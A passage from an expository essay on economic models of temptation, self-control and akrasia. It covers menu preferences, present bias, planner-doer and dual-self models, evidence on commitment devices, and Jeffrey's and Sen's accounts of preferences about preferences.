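| Broccoli | 3 | 3 |
| Broccoli and one snack | 1.5 | −1 |
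| Broccoli and both snacks | 0 | −5 |

The two explanations rank these menus in the same order but predict different lunches. When both snacks are on the menu, the uncertain dieter always eats whichever one she turns out to crave. The dieter with both cravings always eats the broccoli, and loses 4 units of utility for each snack she resists. Oddly, as Dekel and colleagues acknowledge, she would still lose utility for not eating the chips even if she gave in and ate the cake.

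Uncertainty can also explain why a dieter might want a compromise on the menu. If the menu already has broccoli and ice cream, she may want low-fat frozen yogurt added. She may also prefer a menu of broccoli and yogurt to one with only yogurt, because she might then keep to her diet. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model she cannot have both preferences. If adding broccoli improves a menu of yogurt, she must expect to choose broccoli over yogurt whenever both are available, so adding yogurt to a menu with broccoli could only tempt her. A dieter who doesn't know how strong her craving will be can have both preferences, because she may choose broccoli on some days and yogurt on others.

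To allow for such cases, Dekel and colleagues replace Set Betweenness with two weaker axioms. The first is that every menu contains an item she would be at least as happy to commit to as to have the whole menu. The second is based on the idea that if adding an item improves a menu, she must sometimes choose that item. If the menu already had something better for her to commit to, she expects to stray from it sometimes, so she should strictly prefer committing to it over having the enlarged menu. These axioms lead to a more general formula, in which the value of a menu is an average over the cravings she might have, and each craving can combine several temptations.

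Even this formula excludes some plausible feelings about food. A dieter might prefer {yogurt, ice cream} to {yogurt} because she can feel virtuous about turning down the ice cream. She would then prefer the menu with both items to either item alone.

### When resisting gets harder

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, each extra unit of temptation is as hard to resist as the last. Dean (2022) points out in *Preference for Commitment* that if a diner can choose no dessert over a small one, and a small dessert over a large one, she must also be able to choose no dessert over a large one. This is because her choices at lunch maximise u + v whatever else is on offer, so adding an item to the menu can't change which of two other items she prefers.

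Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, argue that people may not behave like this, because resisting a large temptation may be disproportionately hard. A dieter might skip dessert when only a small one is available, but take the small one when there is also a large one. They replace the cost of self-control with an increasing function φ of the gap in temptation:

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) − φ(max over y in A of v(y) − v(x))]

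The function is convex, which means that each further unit of resistance costs at least as much as the one before. For illustration, let φ(w) = w² and suppose the dieter has these utilities:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| No dessert | 20 | 0 |
| Small dessert | 10 | 2 |
| Large dessert | 5 | 4 |

Her choice then depends on what else is on the menu:

| Menu | No dessert | Small | Large | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
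| None or small | 20 − 4 = 16 | 10 | – | None |
| Small or large | – | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 | Small |
| None or large | 20 − 16 = 4 | – | 5 | Large |
| All three | 20 − 16 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 | Small |

If the cost were w instead of w², she would skip dessert whenever she could.

Noor and Takeoka keep Set Betweenness but drop Independence. Suppose the dieter must choose now, but her choice has only a one-in-four chance of taking effect, and otherwise she gets coffee whatever she chose. The gap in temptation shrinks to a quarter. If the cost of resisting is proportional to the square of that gap, it falls to a sixteenth, whereas Independence would require it to fall to a quarter. So she might give in to a dessert she is certain to get, but resist the same dessert when she has only a small chance of getting it.

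A different explanation is that a tempting menu weakens self-control. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, support this with an experiment by John List. Some players had $10 and could give up to $5 to other players, who had $5. They gave $1 on average. When they could also take $1 from the other player, few did, but the average gift fell to zero. Noor and Takeoka suggest that the more selfish option strengthened the temptation to be selfish. But the option to take money may instead have changed what players thought was fair, which need not involve temptation.

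Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, treat willpower as a limited stock. Their agent chooses the item with the highest u among those for which the gap in temptation between it and the most tempting item available is no larger than her stock. A dieter with the utilities above and a stock of 3 would skip dessert if the only alternative were the small one, because that gap is 2. If the large dessert were also available, skipping dessert would require a stock of 4, so she would take the small one. In this model, two people with the same u and v can differ in willpower, which Dean notes is impossible in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

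### Testing menu preferences in the laboratory

How a person ranks menus in the morning depends on what she expects to choose at lunchtime, and that expectation may be wrong. Dean describes a diner who signs a contract to pay $2 if she eats a burger. She expects the penalty to make her choose the salad, but she has underestimated her craving, so she eats the burger and pays the $2, which leaves her worse off than if she hadn't signed.

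Toussaert compared people's expectations with their behaviour in a laboratory experiment. Subjects did a tedious attention task for pay. The temptation was to give up some of the pay to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Toussaert asked subjects to rank three options: doing the task without access to the story, having a choice between the two, and getting the story for certain. A random procedure then determined whose preferences took effect, so some subjects who had wanted no access to the story faced the choice anyway.

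Between 23% and 36% of subjects, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked having no access to the story first, having a choice second, and getting the story last. Someone who is tempted but expects to resist would rank the menus this way. Only 2.5% ranked them like someone who expects to give in. Among those who faced the choice, just one of the subjects who had expected to resist read the story, compared with over 20% of the others.

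The ranking alone doesn't show that resisting was a strain for these subjects. In the restaurant example, menu values of 10, 6 and 4 described a diner who resists a burger, with the strain of resisting lowering the meal's value by 4. They also describe a diner who feels no such strain but expects to give in two times out of three, since a third of 10 plus two-thirds of 4 is 6. Toussaert therefore asked subjects what they thought they would do, and nearly all of those with the self-control ranking predicted that they would resist. Most of them are therefore unlikely to have chosen that ranking because they expected to give in sometimes. Subjects also did worse at the task when they had access to the story, which suggests that having the choice was a strain, though this result was not specific to those with the self-control ranking.

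The experiment tested the behaviour that most clearly distinguishes this theory from the standard model, but it did not test all four axioms. Subjects had to rank every menu, with ties allowed, so their rankings were complete and transitive by design. Toussaert assumed Continuity and Independence without testing them.

Demand for commitment seems to depend heavily on the setting. Toussaert reports that Dean and McNeill found no sign of it when people chose between menus of work contracts. In a weight-loss challenge, however, many participants wanted to exclude unhealthy foods from the lunches they could be reimbursed for, though Toussaert did not observe what they ate. In *Dishonesty*, Caliari and Soraperra (2025) applied Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to opportunities to cheat. Only 5% of their participants would pay to avoid such an opportunity, and 90% planned consistently. This suggests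 that most people who cheat in experiments are not giving in to a temptation they would rather avoid, though someone only slightly tempted might also refuse to pay.

### Is the tempted diner akratic?

When the burger's v is 8, the diner eats it at lunch, although in the morning she would have committed to the salad. The question of whether she acts against her own judgement has two answers.

On one view she never does. To describe what happens at lunchtime, Gul and Pesendorfer rank pairs of a menu and an item chosen from it, by

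U*(A, x) = u(x) + v(x) − max over y in A of v(y).

When both meals are on the menu, eating the burger scores 4 and resisting it scores 10 − 8 = 2. So once the burger is available, eating it is her best choice by the same ranking she had in the morning. She is like the person who eats chocolate mousse because he thinks it is the better dessert overall, except that she gives in partly because resisting would be unpleasant.

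On the other view, u represents her judgement. Dekel and colleagues usually interpret the commitment ranking as the agent's view of what is "normatively appropriate", though they say this is not a formal part of their model. Noor and Takeoka call it her normative preference, meaning her perspective on what she should choose. The diner then judges the salad better by 10 to 4 but eats the burger. Because u represents her judgement and u + v determines her choice, she can be akratic without the contradiction that arises when one function has to represent both.

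However, u does not quite represent the judgement that an akratic person acts against. It compares being served only a salad with being served only a burger. A person can prefer to be served the salad and still think, once the burger is in front of her, that resisting it isn't worth the effort. To be akratic, she would have to think that resisting was better, even allowing for the effort.

Suppose Ruth and another smoker, Nina, would both pay to have no cigarettes in the house, and both expect to smoke if there are any. When they light up, Nina thinks an evening of craving would be worse than a cigarette, while Ruth thinks she would do better to put up with the craving. Only Ruth is akratic, but the same u and v can describe them both.

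We can't tell from U* which of them is akratic, because Gul and Pesendorfer assume that people choose whatever U* ranks highest. Ruth's smoking therefore can't show that she judged smoking best. Dekel and colleagues have a related doubt about ranking pairs at all. To compare two items that a diner would not choose from a menu, we have to ask which she would rather be forced to take, but if she is forced, it is unclear in what sense the menu is available to her.

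An akratic action also has to be free, so the agent must be able to resist. In the willpower model, a dieter may have too little willpower to skip dessert. If we take this literally, she is unable to resist, like Hare's Medea, so she isn't akratic whatever she judges best. The formula for overwhelming temptation doesn't specify whether the diner is unable to resist or just never does. In Gul and Pesendorfer's main formula, resisting always has a finite cost, so the diner could resist, but neither u nor v represents whether she thinks she should.

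## What changes when one agent is modelled as several selves?

Gul and Pesendorfer's tempted diner has one ranking of menus that stays the same from morning to lunchtime. Other economists describe similar behaviour by giving one person several selves, each with its own utility function. The selves may follow one another, so that Ruth wants to abstain in the morning and to smoke after dinner. Or they may coexist, with a far-sighted self trying to restrain an impulsive one.

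### Selves in sequence

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to revise a plan will keep to it when nothing unexpected happens. His consumer divides a fixed stock of goods over a period and gives the enjoyment at each date a weight that depends on how far away the date is. He showed that she can be sure of keeping to her plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each year of delay. Suppose that in 1956 she decides how much to consume in 1957 and 1958. At a constant discount rate, 1958 might count for 95% as much as 1957, and it would still do so when 1957 arrived. If the rate isn't constant, the relative weight of the two years changes as they approach, and so does the best plan.

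An agent is dynamically inconsistent when she ranks the same future options differently at different times, with no new information. Giving extra weight to a particular date doesn't cause this. A person might care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but he can give that date the same extra weight however near it is.

Strotz suspected that most people are born overvaluing whatever is close. The formula that economists now use most often for this, largely because of David Laibson's work in the 1990s, is quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

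Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the utility she gets on day t, and δ is an ordinary discount factor, which reduces the weight of utility a little more for each day of delay. The present-bias factor β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of every day after today by the same extra proportion. This β is unrelated to the β in the formula for noisy choice. If β is 1, the discount rate is constant and her plans are consistent. If β is less than 1, she gives the day after tomorrow δ times as much weight as tomorrow when she plans today, but only βδ times as much when tomorrow comes.

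Suppose the agent's β is 0.7 and her δ is 1, so present bias is her only form of discounting. A task lowers her utility by 6 units on the day she does it and raises it by 8 the day after.

- Seen from a day ahead, the task is worth 0.7 × (−6) + 0.7 × 8 = 1.4, so she plans to do it.
- On the day itself, it is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, so she drops it.

The task looks worthwhile in advance whatever her β is, because 8 is more than 6, but she will drop it on the day if β is below 6/8.

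### Foreseeing the change

A naive agent expects her later selves to carry out today's plan. A sophisticated agent knows they will be as biased towards their own present as she is towards hers. Strotz called people who never learn to deal with this inconsistency "spendthrifts", and described two strategies for those who do. The first is precommitment, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The second is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually follow.

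Consistent planning treats one person's decision as a game between her daily selves. Each self controls only that day's action, so to choose well she has to predict how later selves will respond. Strotz compared the person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest decides how to share out each year's income from an estate. Every year the eldest dies and the next brother, who has his own favourites, takes over.

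To see the difference that foresight makes, suppose the agent with β = 0.7 has four days to write a report and must finish it by the fourth. The cost of writing it rises each day. (Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave a well-known example of the same form.)

| Day | Cost if she writes it that day | Naive agent's estimate of the cost of waiting | Sophisticated agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
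| 1 | 6 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 | 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 | 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 |
| 4 | 15 | – | – |

The naive agent always thinks she will write the report tomorrow, and ends up writing it at a cost of 15. The sophisticated agent works backwards. She sees that her day-3 self would put the report off until day 4, so she writes it on day 2, at a cost of 8. On day 1 she waits, because she can rely on her day-2 self to write it. An agent without present bias would have written it on day 1.

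Foresight can also make things worse. Suppose the same four numbers measure the pleasure of drinking a bottle of wine that improves each day. The naive agent plans to wait until day 4, when the wine will be worth 15, but gives in on day 3 and enjoys 11. The sophisticated agent knows that she would give in on day 3, so on day 2 she would compare 8 now with 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 and drink the wine. Knowing this too, on day 1 she compares 6 with 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and drinks it immediately.

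Many people are probably somewhere between the two. Masatlioglu and colleagues cite a review of studies in which people underestimated how strongly hunger, drug craving or curiosity would affect them. A partly naive agent may therefore accept a penalty too small to change what she does, like the diner who agreed to pay $2 if she ate a burger. Suppose the agent facing the original task thinks her β is 0.74. She expects the task to look 0.08 short of worthwhile on the day, so a fine of 0.1 seems enough, but the shortfall will actually be 0.4.

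Games between selves can have more than one equilibrium. If a task has no deadline, for example, there may be an equilibrium in which the selves on even-numbered days always do it and those on odd-numbered days never do, each responding sensibly to the others. In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) regard such cycles as artificial and would be surprised to see them in real behaviour.

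### Why take the earlier self's side?

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) thought that modelling a person as a sequence of selves left out self-control. They imagined a man who prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon but always prefers meat by dinner time. If he shops at three, it isn't obvious that he should buy the fish. But if a man always orders too much at restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, it makes sense for him to phone in his order at three, because he regards his later preference as a distortion. A change of preference explains why an earlier self might want to bind a later one, but not why the person as a whole should agree with the earlier self.

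They took a distinction from the political theorist Donald McIntosh between discontinuity of purpose, where a person's preferences change over time, and incoherence of purpose, where they conflict at a single moment. The distinction matters for akrasia. If Ruth is a sequence of selves, her after-dinner self has only one ranking, with smoking at the top. She has changed her mind since the morning, but nothing in the model represents her thought, as she lights the cigarette, that she would do better not to.

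### A planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler's finished model, published in 1981, puts two kinds of self in the person at once. There is one doer for each period and a single planner for all periods. The doer in period t controls that period's consumption, cₜ, and maximises only its own satisfaction, Zₜ(cₜ), which always rises with consumption. The planner consumes nothing and has preferences V(Z₁, Z₂, …) over the satisfaction of all the doers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes the doer as concerned with current utility and the planner with lifetime utility.

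The conflict arises because the doers share a budget. If the person has 100 to spend over two periods and can access all of it now, the first doer will spend 100 and leave the second with nothing, even if the planner would like them to have 50 each. The planner is like an employer whose staff have different interests from its own. It can make the doer feel guilty about overspending, which also spoils some of the pleasure, or it can put the money out of the doer's reach.

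The planner-doer model explains some otherwise puzzling institutions. For years, many Americans saved for Christmas in special clubs that paid no interest, when an ordinary savings account would have paid some. A consumer with a single self, sure of her future choices, would have no use for such a club, but a planner would, because the doers can't easily spend the money in it. According to *Unfinished business*, a later paper on the framework, the 1981 version of the model didn't properly account for temptation or for the way people divide their money into mental accounts, and a revised version in 1988 addressed some of this.

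### The dual-self model

Fudenberg and Levine model self-control as a game with two moves in each period. A long-run self moves first and decides how much self-control to exert. Exerting it changes what the short-run self wants but reduces the utility of both. The short-run self then chooses whatever gives it the most utility in the current period. The two selves have the same preferences about the current period, but each short-run self cares only about its own period, while the long-run self maximises the discounted sum of utility over all periods.

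The cost of control for an action is the utility lost in making the short-run self willing to choose it. In the simplest version, this is proportional to what the short-run self gives up:

C(a) = γ × [highest u available today − u(a)]

The long-run self can always bring about the action it prefers by incurring this cost, C(a). The game between the selves provably has the same solutions as a problem with one decision-maker, who maximises the discounted sum of u(a) − C(a). In this version, the model also satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms for menus, with immediate pleasure as the temptation.

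In the task that gives −6 today and 8 tomorrow, again with no discounting, the short-run self gets 0 from skipping and −6 from doing it, so the self-control needed to do it lowers the agent's utility by a further 6γ. Doing the task is then worth −6 + 8 − 6γ = 2 − 6γ, and she does it only if γ is below 1/3. If γ is 0.5, doing it is worth −1 and she skips it. If she could have bound herself the day before, the short-run self would have been indifferent, since none of the loss fell on that day. Self-control would then have lowered her utility by almost nothing, and the task would have been worth 2. Like the quasi-hyperbolic agent, she wants to do the task when she looks ahead but not when it is due. For a single task of this kind, the two models predict the same choices when β = 1/(1 + γ).

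The dual-self and quasi-hyperbolic models disagree about when she writes the report with the four-day deadline. A β of 0.7 corresponds to a γ of 3/7, so self-control raises the cost of writing the report by that fraction on each of the first three days. On day 4 she has to write it, so there is no self-control cost. The four costs are then about 8.6, 11.4, 15.7 and 15, and the long-run self has her write the report on day 1. If γ were above 1.5, it would wait until day 4. No value of γ would make it choose day 2, when the sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent writes the report. The modeller's choice of selves therefore affects the prediction, even when both models fit the simplest evidence equally well.

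Fudenberg and Levine also use the model to explain attitudes to money. A person decides at the bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. Nothing at the bank is tempting, so she can limit her spending by taking the right amount, and at the nightclub she spends it all. If she unexpectedly wins a small sum there, she spends that too, but she saves part of a large win. This could explain why people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 but would accept an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. For someone with $300 in her pocket and $300,000 in savings, the small bet puts a third of the evening's spending at risk, while the large one is a gamble on her wealth.

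An experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin gives more direct evidence on the cost of self-control. They asked people to memorise a number, then walk to a table and choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With real desserts on the table, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, against 41% of those remembering two. When the desserts were only photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%. Fudenberg and Levine take this to show that other mental work makes self-control harder. They add that if memorising uses up capacity for self-control, resisting temptation probably does too, so the cost should rise more than proportionally with the strength of the temptation. That would put their model outside Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, which also exclude the choices of the dieter who skips dessert only when the large one isn't on offer.

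### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower without a planner. In *Cardinal Anomalies* (2015), he describes a person who repeatedly chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. If she considers only today's choice, she may take the smaller reward. But if she sees it as a test case for how she will choose in similar circumstances, she has a whole series of later rewards at stake. This resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma with her expected future selves, in which each self would prefer to take the smaller reward while the others wait, but all do better if they all wait. Ainslie uses the term "personal rules" for the resolutions that distinguish cooperating from defecting.

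Ainslie uses discount curves of a different shape, but the same effect appears with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. For the agent with β = 0.7, doing the task today is worth −0.4, while doing it on any later day is worth 1.4, seen from today. If a lapse today meant that she would also skip one later task, doing today's would be worth −0.4 + 1.4 = 1, so she would do it. With ten later tasks at stake, she would do today's even if a lapse made her only about 3 percentage points less likely to do each of them.

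Skipping today's task doesn't stop her from doing tomorrow's, and if she would do tomorrow's anyway, she may as well take today off. Ainslie's account therefore depends on tomorrow's self caring about today's record. That self might care because it will also find the task worth −0.4 on its own, and will do it only if it expects the selves after it to keep to the rule. A lapse today is evidence that they won't. If Ruth smokes on Tuesday "just this once", her Wednesday self has less reason to think that abstaining will achieve anything.

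By the same reasoning, a person can get stuck. If she is sure that she will skip the later tasks whatever she does today, only the −0.4 counts, and she skips today's as well. Always keeping the rule and never keeping it can both be stable, and one lapse can move her from the first to the second. Fudenberg and Levine consider it an advantage that their model usually has a single solution, though they accept that several may suit some situations. A smoker's complete relapse after one cigarette, following months of holding out, seems to be such a situation.

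How well a smoker's personal rule works depends on what exceptions it allows. "No cigarettes" leaves little room for argument. But if she allows herself to smoke on special occasions, the self that wants a cigarette can decide that today is special and smoke without seeming to break the rule.

### Evidence from savings, work and gyms

If people are dynamically inconsistent and know it, some of them should choose to restrict themselves. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked up their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 of those offered it (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points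 more in the group offered the account than in the control group.

That comparison includes people who turned the account down, so the result can't be due only to keen savers signing up. Why people wanted the account is less certain. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about immediate rewards than about distant ones were more likely to open one, as the theory predicts. But a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for money, and a person with no inner conflict might want that.

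Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested directly for the inconsistency in *Working over Time* (2015). Their subjects divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between an earlier and a later date, once in advance and again when the earlier date had arrived. They assigned roughly 9% more work to the earlier date when it was still in the future. The estimated present-bias factor was about 0.9 for work but 0.97 for money, which suggests that experiments with cash payments can miss the effect. People don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, so they may not enjoy an early payment any sooner.

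Subjects could also choose whether to bind themselves to their advance plans. When this was free, 59% leaned towards commitment, and they tended to be more present-biased than the rest. Only about one in ten would pay 25 cents for it. Demand was therefore weak, though some of it came from the people the theory predicts would want commitment.

Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give reason to doubt that taking up a contract reveals self-knowledge. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that paid them depending on how often they went. Members who declined could have the same payment without conditions, so the contracts could only lose them money. Many signed up to go more often, and they then exercised more. But about half of those who took a contract for going more often also took one for going *less* often. It is hard to think of a self-control problem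 that would make someone want both. Take-up also had little to do with how present-biased people were, or thought they were. Giving members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, although that awareness should make people want commitment more.

Carrera and colleagues conclude that people make considerable errors in valuing commitment contracts and have mistaken beliefs about their own inconsistency. This also weakens the inference from commitment to conflict in the menu model, since a strict preference for the smaller menu might be a mistake. Better evidence would be that people are willing to pay for commitment, or that those who choose it tend to be those who measurably break their plans. The effort experiment found that tendency but little willingness to pay.

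Turning down commitment doesn't show that someone is consistent either. Strotz thought that people would commit themselves far more often if they knew what the future held. If there is more than a one in seven chance that the task that normally costs 6 will cost 20, committing to it in advance is worse than leaving it undone, so even a sophisticated agent with a β of 0.7 should refuse. People can also limit themselves without a contract. Fudenberg and Levine mention smokers who buy cigarettes by the pack, although cartons are much cheaper, to avoid having many in the house. If shops could sell cigarettes only on the first day of the month, some of these smokers might stock up and smoke more.

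Broken plans also have several possible explanations. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that people were slow to cancel health-club memberships, and attributed this to present bias that the members didn't fully foresee. Fudenberg and Levine suggest that members may instead have misjudged how unpleasant the gym would be or how much good it would do them. New members may know little about a gym, whereas they have had a lifetime to learn how impulsive they are.

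### Are the selves parts of a mind?

A sceptic can say that someone modelled as a planner and a doer is one person who cares about more than one thing, and that economists have only named her motives. The modellers mostly don't deny this. Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Fudenberg and Levine say that their model could equally describe a single self whose behaviour comes from two interacting subsystems, and their theorem turns the game between selves into one person's decision problem. Strotz called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" to make a point about how hard it is to compare those individuals' interests, rather than about psychology.

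How much a model with two selves implies about the agent's mind depends on what preferences are. If preferences only summarise behaviour, as in revealed preference theory, the second self needs no more explanation than the first. If they are mental states that cause choices, as Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) assume in *Preference Change*, the model is literally true only if something in the agent's mind corresponds to each self.

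Fudenberg and Levine cite a brain-imaging study by Samuel McClure and colleagues as evidence of that kind. Parts of the limbic system were especially active when people made decisions involving immediate rewards, while areas of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay. Fudenberg and Levine admit that their model fits the brain only crudely, because many regions process rewards and the links between them are more complicated than top-down control. The scans also don't show that there are two agents, since a region can respond more strongly to immediate rewards without ranking options or choosing anything.

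Another problem for a literal reading is that the number of selves depends on how the modeller divides up time. Suppose a task lowers utility by 6 today and raises it by 8 tomorrow. In the dual-self model, doing the task requires self-control if a period lasts one day. If a period lasts two days, both effects fall within one short-run self's lifetime, and that self does the task willingly, even though nothing about the person has changed. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, acknowledge that the standard version is too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and show that the problem goes away if the short-run self looks somewhat beyond the present. This corrects the predictions but makes the short-run self less like a separate agent that exists for a day.

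Models with several selves can be tested even if we treat the selves as a way of speaking. The dual-self model links the strength of temptation to other demands on attention, and the dessert experiment could have contradicted it. Two accounts of a person's selves can also differ on whether she writes her report on day 1 or day 2, which we can observe. These are claims about how her motives interact, and they can be true even if no part of her is an agent in its own right.

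Ruth's akrasia is hard to model even with two selves. If the long-run self in the dual-self model lets her smoke, it has judged that resisting isn't worth the effort. That describes Nina, who thought an evening of craving would be worse than a cigarette. Fudenberg and Levine contrast their model with one by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which an addict sometimes enters a "hot mode" and takes the drug whether or not his cool self wants him to. His cool self may disagree with what he does, but it can't stop him, so he doesn't act freely. Neither model describes Ruth, who could hold out and thinks she would do better to, even counting the effort.

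## How can preferences about preferences be written down?

Nina doesn't think resisting a cigarette is worth the effort, but she may still wish she preferred to abstain. The models with menus or several selves don't represent this wish, because they rank things like meals, menus and levels of consumption, not preferences. Theorists have written such wishes as preferences between propositions, as rankings of whole rankings, and as rankings of the separate comparisons that make up a ranking.

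### Ranking propositions

In Savage's version of expected utility theory, an agent ranks acts, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of nature. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), Richard Jeffrey argued that the agent should rank propositions instead. A proposition is roughly a set of possible states of nature, and Jeffrey treated the agent and her acts as part of nature. An agent named Nina can therefore rank "Nina smokes tonight", just as she can rank "it rains tonight". She can also rank "Nina prefers smoking to abstaining", because her preferences are also part of the world.

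Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences*, from the same year, put one preference inside another. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that it uses a connective, Pref, which joins two sentences into a longer one, much as "implies" does. The longer sentence can then stand on either side of another Pref. If S means "Nina smokes" and A means "Nina abstains", her wish is

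(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A).

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits Jeffrey with the first formal illustration of a smoker like this. Jeffrey's theory uses a desirability function, which is a utility function on propositions. Suppose Nina's looks like this:

| | Prefers smoking | Prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 6 | 1 |
| Abstains | 4 | 10 |

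Nina currently prefers smoking, so she can choose only from the left-hand column tonight. She smokes, because 6 is more than 4. But she would rather have the other preference and act on it, because 10 is more than 6. These two preferences are consistent, because the first compares two acts given her present taste and the second compares two combinations of taste and act.

The desirability of a less specific proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities:

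des(X) = P(w₁ | X) des(w₁) + P(w₂ | X) des(w₂) + …

Suppose Nina would abstain with probability q if she came to prefer abstaining. Having that preference is worth 10q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 9q, which is more than 6 only if q is above 5/9. If she expects to keep smoking most evenings even with the new preference, she is better off without it, because she would regularly act against it.

The numbers also can't be a sum of one value for what Nina does and another for what she prefers. If they were, abstaining would be better or worse than smoking by the same amount in both columns, but it is 2 worse in the left-hand column and 9 better in the right-hand one. Her desirability function must depend on whether her act and her preference match.

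So a utility function excludes second-order preferences only if its domain leaves them out. Nina's utility function represents both her preference for smoking and her wish to be rid of it. The wish can also affect what she does. If a treatment would make her prefer abstaining and act on that preference with probability p, and otherwise leave her smoking as now, its expected utility is 6 + 4p. She should therefore accept the treatment if its drawbacks reduce her utility by less than 4p.

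If "prefers abstaining" means that she judges abstaining better overall, Ruth belongs in the cell worth 1. Nina can rank that outcome and hope to avoid it. But Jeffrey held that an agent's choice ought to be among the highest-ranked of what she takes to be her options, and Ruth's isn't. Ranking propositions therefore doesn't solve the problem that akrasia poses for a single function.

The four numbers also don't show why Nina wants to prefer abstaining. She might want this because abstaining would be more comfortable without a craving, or because she thinks badly of herself for preferring cigarettes. To tell these reasons apart, we would have to split each case further, for example into comfortable and uncomfortable evenings. If she still wanted to prefer abstaining when the comfort was the same, comfort couldn't be her only reason.

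### Ranking whole rankings

Sen's meta-ranking is a ranking whose items are themselves preference rankings. Understanding Society illustrates the idea with someone who wishes he liked vegetarian food more. Suppose Omar likes lamb best, then fish, then vegetable curry, but wishes that his tastes were the other way round. His meta-ranking might put the six strict rankings of these dishes in this order:

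| Place in the meta-ranking | Ranking of dishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | curry ≻ fish ≻ lamb |
| 2 | fish ≻ curry ≻ lamb |
| 3 | curry ≻ lamb ≻ fish |
| 4 | fish ≻ lamb ≻ curry |
| 5 | lamb ≻ curry ≻ fish |
| 6 | lamb ≻ fish ≻ curry (his own) |

Harsanyi's theory would give Omar only two orderings of the dishes. His subjective preferences are the ones he actually has, at the bottom of the table. His ethical preferences are the ones he has when he thinks impartially, and we can suppose they match the ranking at the top. These two orderings don't determine how he would compare the four rankings in between, which matters if he can change his tastes only a little. Suppose he could learn to like fish more than lamb, or curry more than fish, but not both. Learning to like fish more than lamb is better according to his meta-ranking, because it would give him the fourth-placed ranking rather than the fifth.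 Someone else with the same ethical and subjective preferences might think that avoiding animals altogether matters more than which animal one eats, and so choose to learn to like curry more than fish.

A meta-ranking only puts preference rankings in order, so it can't always settle simpler wishes, such as a wish to prefer one dish to another. In Omar's meta-ranking, the rankings in places 1, 2 and 4 put fish above lamb, and the other three put lamb above fish. Whether he should wish to prefer fish to lamb depends on where he would rank curry in each case. Jeffrey's formula would average over these possibilities, but it needs probabilities and desirabilities, which a meta-ranking doesn't include.

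The meta-ranking also doesn't determine what Omar orders for dinner. At least three rules are compatible with it:

- If he chooses by the ranking he has, he orders lamb.
- If he chooses by the ranking he most wants to have, he orders curry.
- If he chooses by the best ranking he can reach by swapping two neighbouring dishes in his own, he orders fish.

Understanding Society notes that a person may choose the vegetarian dish because he prefers an arrangement in which he chooses it, not because he likes it more. But the meta-ranking doesn't imply that he will choose it. Sen's objection to Harsanyi, that two orderings give no basis for choosing when they conflict, therefore also applies to Sen's own proposal unless he adds a rule that connects the meta-ranking to choice.

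*Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander 2011) formalises Sen's distinction between self-centred and reasoned motives and gives a rule for deriving choices from both. Each person has one ordering based on utility and another based on reasons that members of a group share. Silva-Leander calls the reasoned ordering a meta-preference, but it ranks options rather than rankings, so it is formally closer to Harsanyi's ethical preferences. If one ordering ranks x above y and the other ranks them equally, the person chooses x. If the two orderings rank x and y in opposite orders, the rule puts both in the set of chosen options. The rule is least informative about people like Omar, whose two orderings conflict over lamb and curry.

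### Deriving a meta-ranking from a ranking

Few people could write out a complete meta-ranking, because it has to order every possible ranking of the options. Four dishes can be strictly ranked in 24 ways, and twelve dishes in 479,001,600. Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho (2025), in *Measuring Differences of Opinion*, point out that people can rank a dozen alternatives but not all their possible orderings, and that Sen himself thought it unrealistic to assume anyone has a full meta-ranking. They and others therefore derive a meta-ranking from a single ranking of the options.

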